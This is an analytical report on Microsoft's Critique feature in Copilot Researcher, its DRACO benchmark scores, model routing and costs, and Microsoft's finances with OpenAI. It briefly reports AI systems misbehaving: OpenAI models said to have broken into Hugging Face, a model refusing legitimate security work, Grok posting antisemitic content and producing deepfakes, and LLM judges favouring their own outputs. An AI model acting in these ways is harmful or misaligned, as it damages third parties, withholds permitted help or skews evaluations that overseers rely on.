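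That estimate assumes that Microsoft scored each dimension on its own scale of 0 to 100, as the DRACO paper does. If the figures are instead the points that each dimension added to the total, the total rose by almost nine points, and Researcher was behind Perplexity before Critique. The smaller estimate is more plausible, because presentation makes up only about a seventh of the criteria and would have had to improve by roughly 20 points on its own scale to add three to the total.

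The gains in all four dimensions were statistically significant. Microsoft used a paired test, which compares the two systems question by question, and the chance of seeing such differences by luck was below one in 10,000. But counting the 500 runs separately, instead of the 100 questions, would exaggerate the certainty, because repeating the treehouse question five times gives little evidence of how Critique would do on a new question. gauravanand didn't say which way Microsoft counted.

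The gain was significant in eight of the 10 domains. The exceptions were academic questions and "needle in a haystack" tasks, which ask for a single obscure fact. gauravanand attributed both to high variance, and with only about 10 tasks in an average domain, a real gain could easily have gone undetected. But the needle result also fits the way Critique works, because if GPT never finds the fact, such as the architect of the treehouses, Claude can't write a better draft.

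Claude's review therefore seems to have helped, especially with analysis and presentation. Accuracy improved less, although Microsoft promoted the feature largely as a check on errors.

### Did the choice of judge tilt the result?

OpenAI made both the judge and the model that writes Critique's drafts, so the judge may have favored those drafts. Language models tend to overrate their own work. *Play Favorites* (2025) estimated this bias after accounting for answer quality, and found it in GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT and Claude judges also gave higher scores to other models from their own company. The bias was about as large as the score gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, so it could change which of two closely matched models ranked first.

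A detailed rubric doesn't seem to remove this bias. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of answers to medical questions, every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges did, even though it wasn't told who had written the answer. The bias was no weaker without the rubric. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites another study from this year, by Pombal and colleagues, which found that judges grading with rubrics favoured models from their own family.

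The strength of the bias varies widely between models. *UDA* (2025) compared judges' ratings of their own answers with other judges' ratings of the same answers. On one set of questions, judges rated their own answers anywhere from 38% lower to 90% higher than other judges did. Subtracting a standard amount from Microsoft's figures therefore would not correct them.

A bias towards GPT's work would also skew Microsoft's two comparisons in opposite directions. It would favour Critique over Perplexity, which used Claude throughout, because GPT wrote Critique's draft. But it would favour single-model Researcher, which presumably ran on GPT, over Critique, because Claude rewrote Critique's text. The three-point gain from Critique could then be an underestimate.

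DRACO's own results show little sign that GPT-5.2 favours OpenAI. Zhong and colleagues had all three judges grade OpenAI's o3 system and Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5.2 scored them almost level, with Opus 4.5 ahead by 0.2 points. If any of the three judges was partial here, it was Claude Sonnet, which put Opus 4.5 ahead by 9.3 points, whereas Gemini put o3 ahead by 5.4.

The top four systems kept the same order under every judge. *DREAM* (2026), which tested other research agents, also found that changing the judge changed the scores but barely affected the ranking. The use of GPT-5.2 as the judge is therefore unlikely to explain Critique's lead by itself. Microsoft could have settled the question by publishing a score from a second judge, as the DRACO paper did.

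### The missing experiment

Microsoft's support page describes Critique as giving GPT's report "a second reasoning pass with Claude". This adds both a second pass and a second model, and Microsoft measured only the two together. The second pass might help even if GPT did it, since almost any writer improves a draft by going over it again. Claude may also notice things that GPT overlooks.

Separating them would take a few more runs:

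| Draft | Review | What the run would show |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | None | The starting point |
| GPT, with twice the budget | None | Whether more research by one model is enough |
| GPT | GPT | What a second pass adds |
| GPT | Claude | What Critique adds |
| Claude | Claude | Whether Claude could do the whole job |
| Claude | GPT | Whether the order of the two matters |

All the runs except the starting point should use the same amount of computation. Otherwise, one arrangement might score better only because it had more time to search and reason. Among the systems tested in DRACO, Perplexity's best one processed about 779,000 tokens (pieces of text) per task, while OpenAI's o3 system processed about 45,000. gauravanand published no such figures for Critique, although a commenter under the launch post asked about them.

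It would also help to give the GPT and Claude reviewers identical drafts, so that a lucky search didn't decide the result. The judge should come from a third company.

Even if Claude clearly beat GPT as the reviewer, that wouldn't show that two vendors are better than one, because Claude could just be the better model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that GPT's drafts score 55 when GPT reviews them and 57 when Claude does, while Claude's drafts score 57 when GPT reviews them and 59 when Claude does. The two mixed pairs average 57, and so do the two single-company pairs. In this example, mixing vendors adds nothing, and Microsoft would get the best reports by using Claude alone.

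Two vendors are better than one only if the mixed pairs do better than both single-company pairs. Microsoft is well placed to test this because Researcher already runs on GPT alone, on Claude alone and on both. Its paired comparison was apparently sensitive enough to detect a 2.58-point gain with great confidence, so the same method could probably detect a difference of one or two points between reviewers.

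### The closest available test

OpenRouter has run part of this experiment on DRACO, with a product called Fusion. Fusion sends a question to several models at once, and each does its own research. A judge model then lists where the answers agree, contradict each other or leave gaps, and a final model writes one answer from that analysis. Fusion is closer to Council with a merged report at the end than to Critique. But OpenRouter included a run that Microsoft left out, in which a model worked with a second copy of itself.

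| Set-up | DRACO score, Gemini 3.1 Pro as judge |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 alone | 58.8 |
| GPT-5.5 alone | 60.0 |
| Two copies of Opus 4.8 | 65.5 |
| Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 | 67.6 |
| Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.3 |

Opus 4.8 wrote the final answer in the three combined set-ups. Pairing it with a copy of itself added 6.7 points, and replacing the copy with GPT-5.5 added another 2.1. OpenRouter attributed three quarters of the gain to synthesis and one quarter to diversity.

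The second vendor may account for less than a quarter of the gain. Thomas didn't report a margin of error, and a difference of 2.1 points is about the size of the standard error in Microsoft's test. There was also no run with two copies of GPT-5.5, which might have come closer to the mixed pair because GPT-5.5 was slightly better than Opus on its own. OpenRouter makes its money by selling access to many companies' models, so it has a reason to emphasise variety. That makes its finding that most of the gain needs only one company's model more persuasive.

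If Critique's three-point gain divided in the same way, less than one point would come from having a second vendor. This is only a rough guide because a panel and a reviewer work differently. GPT-5.5 did its own research in Fusion, as the models do in Council, whereas a reviewer may be better at spotting problems in a draft.

A vendor's model has to be good as well as different to improve the results. *Surpassing Frontier Performance with Model Fusion* (Thomas, 2026) reports that Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 together scored 66.0 on an earlier version of the test. Adding Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was much weaker on this benchmark, left the score almost unchanged at 65.9. The larger panel did better on academic questions and worse on general knowledge.

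Anthropic has also reported gains from using several copies of its own model together. A team of ten copies of Claude Opus 5 scored 93.6% on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, which was 3.1 points more than the best single copy. The team used more computing power, so the result doesn't show that it was efficient. But either OpenAI or Anthropic could offer Microsoft a multi-agent research system without the other's help.

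A single stronger model can also match a combination of weaker ones. In OpenRouter's June results, Claude Fable 5 alone scored 65.3, about the same as two copies of the weaker Opus 4.8, even though Fable's safety filters blocked seven of the 100 tasks. Microsoft might have gained as much by waiting for the next GPT as by adding a reviewer, though adding a reviewer to that newer model might have improved the results further.

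### Do GPT and Claude make different mistakes?

A reviewing model from another company is most useful if it has knowledge that the writing model lacks. Research on large sets of models suggests that their mistakes overlap a good deal, so Claude may catch fewer of GPT's mistakes than it would if the two models' mistakes were unrelated.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. In one of its two large datasets, every pair of models agreed more often than chance would predict, and in the other 97.5% of pairs did. Models from the same developer agreed more than others, which supports choosing a reviewer from a different developer. But agreement also rose with each model's accuracy, especially when both models were accurate. GPT and Claude are both among the strongest models,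 so they probably share more mistakes than two weaker models from different companies would.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) offers a way to choose a pair of models by measuring how often they give the same wrong answer, rather than by company. Each model answers a question five times, which gives 25 pairings of answers. Suppose the right answer is A. One model answers A once and B four times, and the other answers A once, B three times and C once. Both are right in one pairing, so at least one is wrong in the other 24. Both answer B in 12 of those 24, so they share a failure 50% of the time. Microsoft could use a measure like this to pick the reviewer that shares the fewest failures with GPT, which might be Claude or a model from a third supplier.

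*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how shared mistakes limit the benefit of combining models. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the majority sometimes chose a wrong one.

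Critique has an advantage over a vote because Claude is supposed to check that a reliable source supports each key claim, so it doesn't have to rely on its memory of Colombian law. The Colombian study recommends better models or better grounding in sources, and suggests that consensus would help little. But a GPT reviewer could also check sources, so shared mistakes weaken the argument for a second vendor more than the argument for a second pass.

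A better argument for Claude is that models tend to favor their own work when judging it. A GPT reviewer would probably overrate a GPT draft, even without knowing who wrote it, and leave weak passages unchanged. Claude should be less prone to this. However, the studies of this bias measured how models rank or score finished answers, and a model that gives its own draft a high score may still correct it competently when told to look for missing sources. Testing GPT as a reviewer of GPT drafts would show whether it does.

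### Later DRACO scores

Newer DRACO scores are much higher than Critique's, but most of them come from different judges. Steel.dev's *DRACO* (2026), a public table last updated on 23 June, ranks Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 first, with 86.4. Anthropic ran that test itself, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge. Steel.dev warns against comparing scores across judges, and points out that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4 in Anthropic's test and 58.8 in OpenRouter's. Critique's 57.4 came from a GPT-5.2 judge, so it isn't comparable with the scores from either test.

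A model's score depends on its tools as well as on the judge. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 40.6 in OpenRouter's test in May and 60.3 in June, after OpenRouter had given the models a tool for running commands. The June score surprised Thomas, who suggested that a fixed limit on tool use had held back some of DeepSeek's competitors. When scores vary this much, a DRACO score from one company is of little use in judging a product that another company tested.

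No independent test of Critique seems to have appeared by December 2026, and Steel.dev's table doesn't include it. Microsoft got its result with the models of March 2026, and gauravanand didn't name the exact versions. Both suppliers have since replaced their leading models, so the benefit of a review could have grown or shrunk.

An outsider with a Copilot licence and access to Frontier could check part of the result, because DRACO's tasks, rubrics and grading software are public. They could use Researcher's menu to compare GPT alone, Claude alone and Critique. If Claude alone did as well as Critique, that would be strong evidence that this feature does not need two vendors. The menu has no option for GPT to review its own draft, so only Microsoft can run that test inside Researcher.

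## After Critique, did Microsoft combine models or choose among them?

Microsoft mostly chose among models in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Between April and December 2026, it added one model after another and built software to pick one for each task, but it doesn't appear to have released another Copilot feature like Critique. The practice of combining models spread at GitHub instead, where several models now review the same code change.

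From 27 April to 17 November, Microsoft listed ten announcements of new OpenAI or Anthropic models for Copilot and no new mode that combines them. The list leaves out the Grok models that Copilot gained in September, so it could also have left out a smaller feature that combines models.

### Swapping one supplier for another

Copilot Cowork had been the part of Copilot most dependent on Anthropic, because Microsoft had built it on Claude. Microsoft released it to customers worldwide on 16 June. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft’s Copilot Cowork Gets Model Choice Plus Usage-Based Billing*, reported that customers in the Frontier program could already use OpenAI's GPT-5.5 instead of Claude Opus 4.8 or Sonnet 4.6. Microsoft was also preparing its own model, Cowork 1, to "handle tasks at a substantially lower cost".

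On 9 July, four months after Microsoft announced Cowork, OpenAI's new GPT-5.6 became its "preferred" model, according to IDM's *OpenAI Wins Back the Copilot Default*. Cowork had launched with the same harness as Anthropic's own product, so an OpenAI model was now doing the reasoning in a product Microsoft had developed with OpenAI's rival. Cowork did depend on Claude in March, but that dependence turned out to be fairly easy to undo.

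Microsoft changed direction even faster in the Office apps. It made Claude the default in Excel and PowerPoint in May, with Word due to follow later in the year. Two months later, GPT-5.6 became the preferred model in all three, and in Copilot Chat. The meaning of "preferred" is unclear. IDM noted that Microsoft hadn't said whether it would reverse the May defaults, and Quartz (2026) attributed the "preferred" label to OpenAI.

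Parekh's October account is better evidence of a real shift. It concerns agent mode, now the default setting, in which OpenAI and Anthropic models reason for longer about a task in an Office app. As OpenAI's models caught up with Anthropic's, Lamanna had agent mode rely more on OpenAI. Parekh gives no figures for how much work moved to OpenAI.

### Microsoft's own models, and Grok

Microsoft introduced seven MAI models at Build, its developer conference, in early June. They included its first reasoning model, MAI-Thinking-1, and models for images, transcription, voice and code. MAI-Thinking-1 is midsized, with 35 billion active parameters, the ones used for any one piece of text. It matched Claude Opus 4.6 at coding in blind tests, according to *Microsoft is reportedly ditching OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models* (Wheatley, 2026). By then, Copilot customers already had Opus 4.8, a newer Claude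 than the one Microsoft's best new model had matched.

A cheaper model can still be useful without being the best, though. In July, Bloomberg reported that Microsoft had moved "tens of thousands of prompts" in Excel, Outlook and similar products from outside suppliers' models to MAI models to save money. Wheatley's article describes this as a small fraction of Microsoft's AI use, since Copilot handles many millions of prompts a week, although its headline calls the move "ditching" OpenAI and Anthropic. Even 90,000 prompts a week would be less than 2% of five million. Stan (2026), in *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps*, also found that OpenAI and Anthropic still handled most Copilot traffic. Microsoft used MAI models where they were cheaper or where customers' rules on data location favoured them.

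Nadella made a stronger claim on Microsoft's earnings call later that month. He said that for common tasks in Excel, MAI-Code-1-Flash gave quality comparable to GPT-5.6 at lower cost (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Nadella Touts AI Model Choice, Resilience*). This claim is limited to common tasks. A small model that can write an ordinary spreadsheet formula can take over many requests without being able to build a financial model.

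Microsoft gave the same model a more prominent role in GitHub Copilot. Foley reported in June that MAI-Code-1-Flash was replacing OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the default in the automatic setting for individual users. In August, GitHub (2026) began rolling out an updated version of MAI-Code-1-Flash, along with Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

Microsoft added another outside supplier to Office in September, when it began offering Grok models from SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, in Word, Excel and PowerPoint, starting with Frontier customers. buckleyPLANET's *Grok Bot versus Claude* (2026) describes the resulting menu of Auto, GPT, Claude and Grok, and argues that IT administrators now have to decide whether to allow Grok. Besides its quality and price, they have to consider whether they trust the supplier. Grok posted antisemitic content in July 2025, and people later used its image tools to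 make sexualised deepfakes, including of minors, which led several regulators to investigate.

Microsoft kept adding models from its two main suppliers through the autumn. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol arrived on 22 September, and Office Watch's *GPT 6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in Copilot* (2026) reported the next pair less than two weeks later. *New models and auto-routing come to M365 Copilot* (2026), by the blogger rquickenden, mostly describes the user or Copilot picking the most suitable model, although it also says Copilot can now "blend these strengths". In Copilot Studio, however, customers could already mix models within one agent.

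When GPT-6.2 followed on 20 November, Microsoft told customers in *Available today* (2026) that they could "match the model to the work in front of you". The post listed Chat, Cowork, Copilot Studio and three Office apps as places to use the new models, but didn't mention Researcher or Critique.

### How the router picks a model

Most users leave this matching to Copilot's router, which uses Microsoft's own language model to look for the cheapest adequate one. From the descriptions of Parekh and Millward (2026), in *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*, a request in auto mode goes roughly like this:

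1. The user types a request and leaves the menu on "Auto".
2. The router reads the request and judges what kind of model it needs.
3. It weighs the available models by quality, speed and cost.
4. It sends the request to one of them, which answers.

The second step is the hard one, because the router has to predict how well a model will do before the model has produced an answer. A small model can total an accountant's travel expenses, but if some are in dollars and others in euros, it may return a tidy but wrong figure. The opposite mistake, sending a simple sum to an expensive model, only wastes money. Microsoft will see that waste on its bill, but the wrong figure may go unnoticed unless the accountant checks it.

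At least one large customer, the tyre maker Michelin, turned automatic selection off by default. Masseboeuf (2026), in *Why we turned Copilot's Auto mode off by default*, wrote that Michelin made the change in September after three days of measurements, which contradicted several of Masseboeuf's beliefs about how Auto worked. The post appeared under software engineering on Michelin's engineering blog, so it probably concerns GitHub Copilot. It is still a warning about routing in general, because Michelin had to examine the routing records to learn what the setting was doing.

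On 28 October Nadella told investors that 90% of Copilot queries used auto mode. This is the best available figure for how Copilot works in practice, and it suggests that Copilot normally picks one model. It doesn't mean that 90% of users prefer routing, because auto was already the default in late 2025, according to a roadmap entry from Microsoft (2025), and most people leave defaults alone. At that time the setting only controlled how long GPT-5 thought.

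Some users also had fewer choices. Menard (2026) noted in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Model Picker Changed* that by 7 July 2026 the Copilot Chat menu no longer named any GPT models. It offered Auto, "Quick response", "Think deeper" and, for some users, Claude Opus. After GPT-5.6 arrived, Office Watch complained that customers couldn't tell which of the model's three versions was answering them.

The 90% figure also doesn't measure how much work each supplier gets. It would be the same whether the router sent nearly everything to OpenAI or divided the work evenly. In Researcher, "Auto" meant Critique at launch, so if Nadella's figure includes Researcher, some of those queries went to two models. Long reports are probably a small part of Copilot's traffic, though, so this would make little difference overall.

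### What a second pass costs

OpenAI's models still come at no extra charge, but Parekh reports that Microsoft is on track to pay Anthropic more than $2 billion a year for Claude in Copilot. Spread over the roughly 30 million paid seats Microsoft reported in July, that would be about $67 per seat per year, or $5.60 a month, which is almost a fifth of the $30 monthly list price. The real share could be higher, because large customers often pay less than the list price.

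Even at "no extra charge," Microsoft needs chips and electricity for every GPT request, and using computing capacity for Copilot leaves less to rent to Azure customers. In July it said it would get some OpenAI models through OpenAI's developer service as well as running them itself. IDM gives no price for that access, so the free arrangement may not cover all of it.

An example with invented prices shows why the difference matters. Suppose a request costs Microsoft 2 cents on a small model of its own, 10 cents on GPT and 40 cents on Claude. Reviewing a draft costs as much as writing one, and the router adds 0.2 cents per request. Out of 100 requests, the small model can handle 70, 20 need GPT, and Claude does noticeably better on the other 10.

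| Arrangement | Invented cost of 100 requests |
|---|---|
| GPT answers every request | $10.00 |
| Claude answers every request | $40.00 |
| GPT drafts and Claude reviews every answer | $50.00 |
| The router picks one model for each request | $7.60 |
| The router picks one model for 90 requests, and GPT and Claude both work on the hardest 10 | $8.60 |

Routing is cheaper here than using GPT for everything, even though it sends some work to the most expensive model. Reviewing every answer costs more than six times as much as routing. Paying 40 cents is trivial if the review improves a report that a manager will take into a board meeting, but wasteful for a request to shorten an email.

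In the same example, if GPT becomes as good as Claude on the last 10 requests, the router can send those to GPT. The bill then falls from $7.60 to $4.60, and Anthropic's income from the 100 requests falls from $4 to zero. This is a simplified version of what Lamanna did with agent mode. With Critique's fixed roles, the bill would stay at $50, because Claude has to review every draft no matter how good GPT has become.

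The last row is probably the most sensible arrangement. With it, Microsoft doesn't have to choose between routing and combining for all of Copilot, because a router can also decide which requests should use two models.

Who pays for the second pass also matters. An ordinary Copilot seat has a flat price, so each additional model call comes out of Microsoft's margin. Since June, Cowork customers have paid for each task in Copilot Credits on top of the seat. According to Foley, the price of a task depends on which model the customer uses, how much company data it retrieves, which tools it calls and how long it runs. GitHub Copilot moved to usage-based billing on 1 June. If customers pay for what they use, Microsoft has much less reason to avoid a second pass, as long as customers think it is worth the money.

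### Where combining models did spread

Microsoft went furthest in combining models at GitHub. GitHub's code review feature reads a pull request (a proposed change to a program) and comments on possible bugs before a developer merges it. In August, GitHub (2026) offered two levels of review, Lite and Balanced, and described Balanced as deeper analysis from "a higher-reasoning model". In September, GitHub announced in *Auto-resolution and analysis updates in Copilot code review* (2026) that several agents now worked together on Lite reviews. GitHub made Balanced the default level on 2 October.

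The most important change came on 6 November, when GitHub's changelog entry *Copilot code review* (2026) announced that Balanced reviews "now use three reviewer models, with another model combining their findings". GitHub therefore made combining models the default in a feature open to paying customers while Critique was still limited to Frontier. The entry doesn't name the models or the companies behind them, so it doesn't prove that every Balanced review uses models from more than one supplier.

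By 1 December there was also a third level, Max. Pogorelec (2026), in *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change*, reported how the three compare in GitHub's tests:

| Level | Reviewers | How Copilot combines their findings | Share of issues caught | Median cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lite | Four | By vote | 57% | $0.19 |
| Balanced | Three | Another AI reviewer checks them | 61% | $1.18 |
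| Max | Eight, across three models | Another AI reviewer checks and combines them | 67% | $7.90 |

The reviewers work independently, which makes this closer to Council than to Critique. With Lite, Copilot publishes a comment only if enough reviewers report the same problem. This removes many false alarms, but it can also discard a real bug that only one reviewer noticed, which is the kind of bug that using different models is meant to catch. The vote among 15 models on Colombian law had the same weakness. Balanced and Max replace the vote with another reviewer that can look things up. In one of GitHub's examples, a reviewer warned that an app would crash if a product was missing. Another file showed that the app already handled this, so Copilot had a reason to drop the warning.

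Max caught ten percentage points more issues than Lite, but it cost about 42 times as much and took 12 minutes instead of four. GitHub recommends Lite while a developer is still working and Max for a final check before merging. On 17 November, GitHub also added a setting called Adaptive, which matches the depth of the review to each pull request, so routine changes get a quick review. As in the last row of the cost example, software sets the amount of work for each task.

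GitHub also compared a pair of models with a single model on the same budget, which Microsoft didn't do when it tested Critique. With a budget of $3 per review for each set-up, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 together caught 66.2% of critical bugs, and GitHub's best single-model set-up caught 61.3%. The pair's lead therefore doesn't come from spending more.

This is better evidence for a second supplier than anything Microsoft published about Critique, but it has limits. The test used ReviewBench, a set of 219 proposed changes from open-source projects. GitHub's own staff built it (Zhou and Carderera de Diego, 2026, *ReviewBench*), and GitHub then used it to develop the product. Pogorelec gives no margin of error for the 4.9-point difference.

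The GitHub result also may not apply to research reports. When several models look for bugs in the same code, each real bug any of them finds is a gain, and another model can often confirm it by reading the code. A report has no such list of bugs to find and confirm. The result also supports Council, whose agents work separately, more strongly than it supports Critique.

The difference in billing may explain why Microsoft combined models more readily at GitHub than in Office. A developer who wants eight reviewers can pay for them, and since November Copilot has shown how many credits each review used. But code review is also unusually well suited to using several models together, and Microsoft hasn't said which reason mattered more.

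### Nadella's reasons and the cost motive

On the July earnings call, Nadella said Microsoft was keeping its harness, memory and company data separate from any one family of models. He said this reduced cost and also kept customers running "because every model is substitutable". As a recent example of why customers might need more than one model, he cited OpenAI models breaking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and said that repairing damage caused by one model might require others. He also said a company shouldn't be "subject to the refusals of one model", since a model may decline to help with legitimate security work.

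In October, Nadella emphasised competition among models, telling investors that Auto mode makes them compete for every prompt and that platforms such as Copilot and GitHub protect customers from being "stuck in any one thing". Customers seem to want some variety. Nadella said the number using models from several providers had grown fivefold between January and July.

Cost explains much of what Microsoft did. It moved simple work to its own cheap models and, once quality was equal, moved agent mode towards OpenAI because OpenAI's models were free to use. Resilience alone wouldn't have required either move. Concern about depending on one supplier might even have been a reason not to send more work back to OpenAI.

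But if Microsoft cared only about cost, it would probably not be paying Anthropic $2 billion a year when it had a free alternative. Some of that money may buy better results on particular tasks, and some may follow from Microsoft's 2025 promise to keep offering Claude. The rest looks like the price of having a second supplier ready. For example, according to GitHub's changelog of 6 November, Copilot can switch to another model when the preferred one for a code review is unavailable, which is the sort of resilience Nadella described.

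Resilience and cost therefore seem to affect different decisions. Resilience is a reason to keep several suppliers under contract, while cost largely determines which of them gets the next request when their quality is similar. Neither is a reason to have two models work on the same report. Of Nadella's arguments, only the one about repairing another model's damage comes close to the idea behind Critique.

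A company that uses Copilot can change models easily, but it still depends on Microsoft for the router, the menu and the connection to its files. Microsoft gives software developers more control. In *Model router in Foundry Models* (2026), it invites them to steer requests themselves and to measure cost and quality on their own work. An office worker whose Copilot is set to "Auto" relies less on OpenAI or Anthropic than before, but more on Microsoft's judgement of which model is good enough.

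## How dependent on OpenAI is Microsoft now?

Microsoft relies on OpenAI's models less than it did in 2023, but it still depends heavily on OpenAI for revenue. If OpenAI stopped supplying models, Copilot could run on Claude, Grok and Microsoft's own models, at a higher cost and probably with some loss of quality. Microsoft would lose about a ninth of its revenue if OpenAI stopped buying from it, and neither Critique nor Copilot's router would replace any of that revenue.

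Microsoft also owns about a quarter of OpenAI, and that stake can gain value when customers leave Copilot for ChatGPT. Microsoft loses those subscribers, but it may earn more from renting computers to OpenAI.

### The agreements of October 2025 and April 2026

The two companies have rewritten their partnership twice since Claude entered Copilot. On 28 October 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced a new agreement as OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. This left Microsoft with a stake of about 27%, worth roughly $135 billion. On 27 April 2026, Microsoft (2026) and OpenAI (2026) published an amendment in almost identical words, so both companies confirm its terms.

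Several of the October terms were to last until OpenAI reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work. OpenAI would declare when it had reached AGI, and an independent panel would check the claim. In April the companies agreed that the revenue share would no longer depend on OpenAI's technical progress and gave it an end date.

| Term | October 2025 | From 27 April 2026 |
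|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products | Through 2032, and exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, but not exclusive |
| Where OpenAI may sell | Access for developers mostly on Azure only, until AGI; other products on any cloud | Everything on any cloud, with new products shipping first on Azure |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | A share of revenue until the panel verifies AGI | The same percentage through 2030, up to a total cap |
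| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | A share of revenue | None |
| OpenAI's Azure purchases | A further $250 billion | No change announced |
| Microsoft's freedom to work with others | May pursue AGI alone or with third parties | No change announced |

OpenAI therefore still pays Microsoft for Azure computing and gives it a share of its sales, which Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026) put at 20%. The announcement doesn't give the size of the cap.

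The payment that ended in April was from Microsoft to OpenAI. PPC Land traced it to the companies' original commercial arrangement. The announcement doesn't specify which Microsoft products the payment covered, so it is unclear whether Copilot became cheaper to run. If anything, the change makes OpenAI's models more attractive to Microsoft.

Microsoft says new OpenAI products will reach Azure before other clouds unless Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to" provide what they need. Read literally, this oddly worded clause lets OpenAI launch elsewhere first only if both conditions hold. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, took it to mean that Microsoft is either unable or unwilling, which would give OpenAI more freedom. The difference could matter if Azure is short of chips when OpenAI wants to release a model.

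### What would Copilot lose without OpenAI?

OpenAI's models still handle a large part of Copilot's work, but Microsoft is less dependent on OpenAI than that suggests, because it has shown with Cowork and agent mode that it can move work between suppliers within months.

The contract protects Microsoft from a sudden loss of supply. It gives Microsoft rights to model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and to the code that runs and adapts the model. Microsoft's annual report, *Form 10-K* (2026), describes these as rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, "including models and infrastructure, for integration into our products". With both, Microsoft can run a GPT model in its own data centres and change how it works, which an ordinary OpenAI customer can't do.

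Microsoft uses that freedom in Researcher. On its earnings call in April, a month after launching Critique, it told investors that it was "innovating on OpenAI IP" to improve its products and lower the cost of running them. One of its two examples was that Researcher adjusts how much it reasons to the complexity of the request, which had made it faster and more accurate. So Microsoft was tailoring OpenAI's technology to Researcher while also adding Anthropic to it through Critique. That is the kind of tuning Lamanna had warned about, since work that relies on access to one supplier's technology is hard to carry over to another's.

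The rights run out after 2032. Under the October terms, Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods ends earlier, in 2030 or when the panel verifies AGI. Since July, Microsoft has planned to get some OpenAI models through OpenAI's own developer service, so it may not run every one of them itself.

If Microsoft lost OpenAI's models, it would mainly lose a good price. It gets those models at no extra charge, while it is on track to pay Anthropic more than $2 billion a year for the part of Copilot's work that Claude does. Moving the rest to Claude would cost far more. Microsoft's own models are cheap, but in 2026 it trusted them mainly with simpler tasks. Copilot could therefore survive without OpenAI, but it would probably earn less per seat, and customers would notice worse results on hard tasks where GPT is currently ahead.

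Losing exclusivity matters less to Copilot than to Azure. A non-exclusive licence still lets Microsoft do everything with GPT that it did before, but other companies can now offer the same models through other clouds, so GPT no longer distinguishes Copilot from its competitors. Some developers presumably chose Azure in order to use OpenAI's models, and they can now go elsewhere for them.

### How much does OpenAI pay Microsoft?

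Microsoft received $24.1 billion from OpenAI in the fiscal year that ended on 30 June 2026, according to its *Form 10-K*. That amount includes the revenue share and cloud services, and was 7.3% of Microsoft's total revenue of $331.8 billion. Xbox brought in $21.8 billion that year, and Windows and devices brought in $17.1 billion.

Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI then rose quickly. Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, found in Microsoft's next quarterly filing that OpenAI had generated $10 billion between July and September 2026. The quarterly average in the previous fiscal year was about $6 billion. Microsoft's total revenue for the quarter was $92.3 billion, according to its earnings release, *FY27 Q1*, so OpenAI accounted for almost 11%.

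OpenAI's current share of Microsoft's revenue is above 10%, a threshold Microsoft uses in its own reporting. Its annual report lists no customer above that threshold in any of the past three fiscal years. If OpenAI stays at its current level, the next annual report will list one.

| Period | Revenue from OpenAI | Microsoft's total revenue | OpenAI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 to June 2026 | $24.1 billion | $331.8 billion | 7.3% |
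| July to September 2026 | $10 billion | $92.3 billion | 10.8% |

OpenAI's share of Microsoft's profit may differ from its share of revenue. Renting out AI chips is expensive for Microsoft. In its Intelligent Cloud segment, which contains Azure, costs rose 44% in fiscal 2026 while revenue rose 30%. Collecting its cut of OpenAI's revenue costs Microsoft almost nothing. Microsoft doesn't divide the $24.1 billion between these two sources in its filing, so nobody outside the companies can work out the profit from it.

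Much of Microsoft's future revenue also depends on OpenAI's commitments. In January, TechCrunch's *Microsoft gained $7.6 billion from OpenAI last quarter* reported that Microsoft's backlog, the revenue it has yet to record from signed commercial contracts, had risen from $392 billion to $625 billion in one quarter. OpenAI accounted for 45% of it, or about $281 billion. By the end of September 2026 the backlog was $677 billion. OpenAI's share would still be more than 40% if its amount had stayed the same, but OpenAI has since used some of its commitment and may have added to it.

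The danger for Microsoft is that it has to build data centres years before they bring in income. As of 30 June, it had signed another $329 billion of leases that had not yet begun, mostly for data centres and with terms of up to 20 years, while the contracts in its backlog had an average duration of about 2.3 years. These leases aren't all for OpenAI, and with demand for AI computing as strong as it was in 2026, Microsoft could probably rent spare capacity to someone else. But OpenAI would be most likely to fail when investors had lost confidence in AI generally, and other customers would then be scarce too.

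There is little sign of trouble so far. OpenAI owed Microsoft $6.0 billion at the end of June, and dasTECHNO's *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (2026) gives $7.2 billion for the end of September. That is around 66 days of revenue at the quarter's average rate, slightly longer than the 30 to 60 days that Microsoft generally allows its customers. Revenue was rising during the quarter, so the 66-day figure overstates the age of the debt. The October agreement also spread the revenue-share payments over a longer period.

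By June 2026 Microsoft had put $11.9 billion into OpenAI over the whole partnership, less than half of what OpenAI paid Microsoft in the latest fiscal year alone. Most of OpenAI's payments must therefore have come from its customers and other investors, and Microsoft depends on their willingness to keep paying. Newsquawk's *Microsoft (MSFT) says AI sales mostly come from OpenAI, according to disclosures* makes a common criticism of such deals, that the seller is financing its own customer, but this can explain only part of what OpenAI pays Microsoft.

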